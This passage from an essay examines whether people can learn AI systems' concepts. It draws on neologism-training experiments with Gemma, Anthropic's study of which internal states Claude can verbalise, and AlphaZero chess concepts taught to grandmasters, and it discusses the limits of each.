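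By that standard, people would need separate words too. Marti and colleagues found that people disagree about whales and finches, yet one word for each animal is enough for most conversations. The argument for separate words is stronger for concepts that have no human counterpart. In a 2016 game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo astonished expert players with what is now known as move 37. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the move may have been based on a general pattern that people don't yet understand.

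They also answer two objections. The first is that the gap will close by itself as models grow, much as the Platonic hypothesis predicts. They reply that a machine with superhuman abilities will have more concepts that people lack. The second is that a long description in existing words would do. They concede that such a description may be possible for any concept, but say it would be awkward to describe a house every time instead of saying "house", and that the short word also lets us form "houseboat" and "courthouse". This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but it doesn't support the stronger claim in their title, because if a long description exists, we can understand the concept with the vocabulary we have.

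A follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), trained new words into Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small model from Google. The researchers kept the model's weights fixed and trained only the embedding of each new word. Each training example contained a question, a request that used the word ("Give me a … answer"), a response that had the desired property, and a response that the model would normally give. Training adjusted the embedding to make the desired response more probable, both in absolute terms and relative to the normal one. For each of seven properties, the researchers trained on 700 questions, with three responses to each, and tested the word on 100 others.

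They then asked the model what the new word meant, although it had never seen a definition. They checked each description by using it in place of the new word and measuring whether the answers changed in the same way. The table gives the change as a percentage of the difference between the model's normal answers and the training examples.

| Property of the answers | New word | Model's description | Best single synonym |
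|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusing to help | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

A stronger model, Gemini, wrote the descriptions by summarising the original model's answers to twelve questions about each word. Gemini may sometimes have picked up on the style of those answers instead of their content.

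Some of the synonyms made no sense to people. In an earlier informal test, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word it had learned from one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced the median length of Gemini's answers from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. Both models come from Google, so they may share this synonym because of how Google trained them.

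Other synonyms may be left over from the training method. Training has to start from some embedding, and for four of the properties the researchers used the embedding of "single". For frequent use of "like", the model gave the synonyms "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". These words hardly affected its answers, and the model had apparently described the starting point of its training. A model's account of its own concept can therefore be quite wrong and has to be tested before anyone relies on it.

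These experiments mostly concern concepts that people already have, such as flattery. Because the model's weights never changed, each new word also had to draw on something the model could already do. Teaching these words is therefore more like giving Joan a name for the cellar smell she already knows than like showing John his first morel.

Another test involved something closer to a machine concept. The researchers trained a new word for answers that Gemini gave a higher probability than it gave a reference answer. English has no ordinary word for this property. Gemma succeeded 67% of the time with the new word, compared with 28% when its prompt contained five examples instead. The word also worked, though less reliably, when combined with words for short answers and for answers containing numbers. Combining with other concepts is part of what makes something a concept. The researchers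 didn't test whether a person could learn the word.

### What a model can put into words

We can learn a concept from a machine by asking about it only if the machine can put the relevant internal state into words. Wes Gurnee, Nicholas Sofroniew, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied which internal states their model, Claude, can put into words in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026).

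Researchers used a method called the Jacobian lens, which measures how much an internal state affects a model's later output, averaged over many contexts. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), this identifies the concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize". The researchers call the set of these states the J-space. Dehaene and Naccache's *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) places the J-space in a band of the model's intermediate layers.

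The J-space seems to hold concepts in a form the model can use for many purposes. For instance, once the concept of France is active there, the model can name the country's capital, currency or continent. But most of what the model does, including grammar and recalling simple facts, doesn't involve the J-space. When researchers prevented Claude from using it, Claude still conversed normally but did badly at more demanding reasoning.

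Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this with humans, who can describe a plan or a mental image but not the brain processing that keeps them upright. The comparison raises the question of consciousness, but as Hugging Face's *J-Space* points out, these experiments don't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

The main consequence for sharing concepts is that asking a model will reveal only part of what it uses, because a state outside the J-space may help produce an answer even if the model can't report that state. The lens finds states by their tendency to become words, so it is badly suited to finding concepts that have no words, which are the ones people would most need to learn. Because it averages over contexts, it could also miss a state that the model puts into words only in rare circumstances.

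### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

Researchers can also look for a machine's concepts in its internal states and teach them to people by example, without naming them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, did this with AlphaZero, a program that became better at chess than any person by playing against itself. AlphaZero had never seen a human game, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be recovered from its network. Schut and colleagues looked instead for concepts that human players didn't have.

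AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations of the game. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with others that it had considered and rejected. At each step, the network represents the preferred continuation by a vector **z**⁺ and a rejected one by a vector **z**⁻. They looked for a vector **v**, with as few nonzero numbers as possible, for which

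**v**·**z**⁺ ≥ **v**·**z**⁻

at every step. Such a vector stands for something that AlphaZero's plan has more of than the alternatives. (For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.) To find advanced concepts, they used only positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move.

This gave them many candidates, which they filtered in two ways:

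- A concept had to be teachable. The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the right move in positions involving the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. It had to learn more than it did from random positions. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
- A concept had to be new. They fed 17,184 positions from human games and as many from AlphaZero's own games into the network, and checked which set of internal states was better for reconstructing the concept's vector. They kept only concepts that AlphaZero's games reconstructed better, which removed another 27.1%.

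The test of novelty is indirect because it compares the states that two collections of games produce in AlphaZero's network. It could miss a concept that a player has but that rarely shows up in games.

Four grandmasters (Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave) then tried to learn the remaining concepts. They first attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. Next they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculated continuations, and finally they attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

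| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but the number of puzzles was small. The percentages are consistent with the first three players each attempting 12 puzzles at each stage and the fourth attempting 16. If so, the four together solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it, and the fourth player solved only one more than before.

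The study also describes no control group. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have got used to looking for the kind of move that AlphaZero prefers. Giving other grandmasters the same tests after showing them unrelated AlphaZero games could rule this out. The researchers made that kind of comparison for the student network but not for the people. The earlier version of the paper said that the results "show" an improvement, but the journal version, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, says only that they "suggest" one.

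The players' comments give some idea of what they learned. In one position, most players would keep attacking the enemy king by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board. This relieves the pressure on the king for a while, but it is the only way to keep the advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as manoeuvres that span the whole board, and say it is hard to label such concepts without oversimplifying them. So if the grandmasters did learn it, they learned it from examples, without a translation, much as John learned about morels.

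Whether they acquired new concepts is less clear. In another puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakens the opponent's position. Human players have long known this trick, but the researchers were surprised that it prepared for giving up the queen, the most valuable attacking piece, in return for a lasting advantage. They think AlphaZero differs from people partly in which concepts it treats as relevant to a position. A grandmaster who comes to value an open line more and a queen less may therefore have changed their conception of chess without gaining a new concept.

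The experiment doesn't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts are beyond people, because the researchers selected the teachable ones. A human player might be able to learn a concept that an earlier version of AlphaZero couldn't, because the human knows other things. But some plans may depend on calculating more variations than anyone can hold in mind. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, conjecture that people can understand the algorithms by which neural networks generalise. They argue that attempts to explain how networks work inside depend on this being true, but that dependence isn't evidence that it is.

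What a person can learn also depends on what that person already knows. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) gives the example of the word "intraepithelial" (meaning within a surface layer of cells), which may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but gibberish to a patient. The patient could learn the word after learning some anatomy. Similarly, AlphaZero's puzzles would probably teach a beginner very little, but that wouldn't mean people can't share its concepts.
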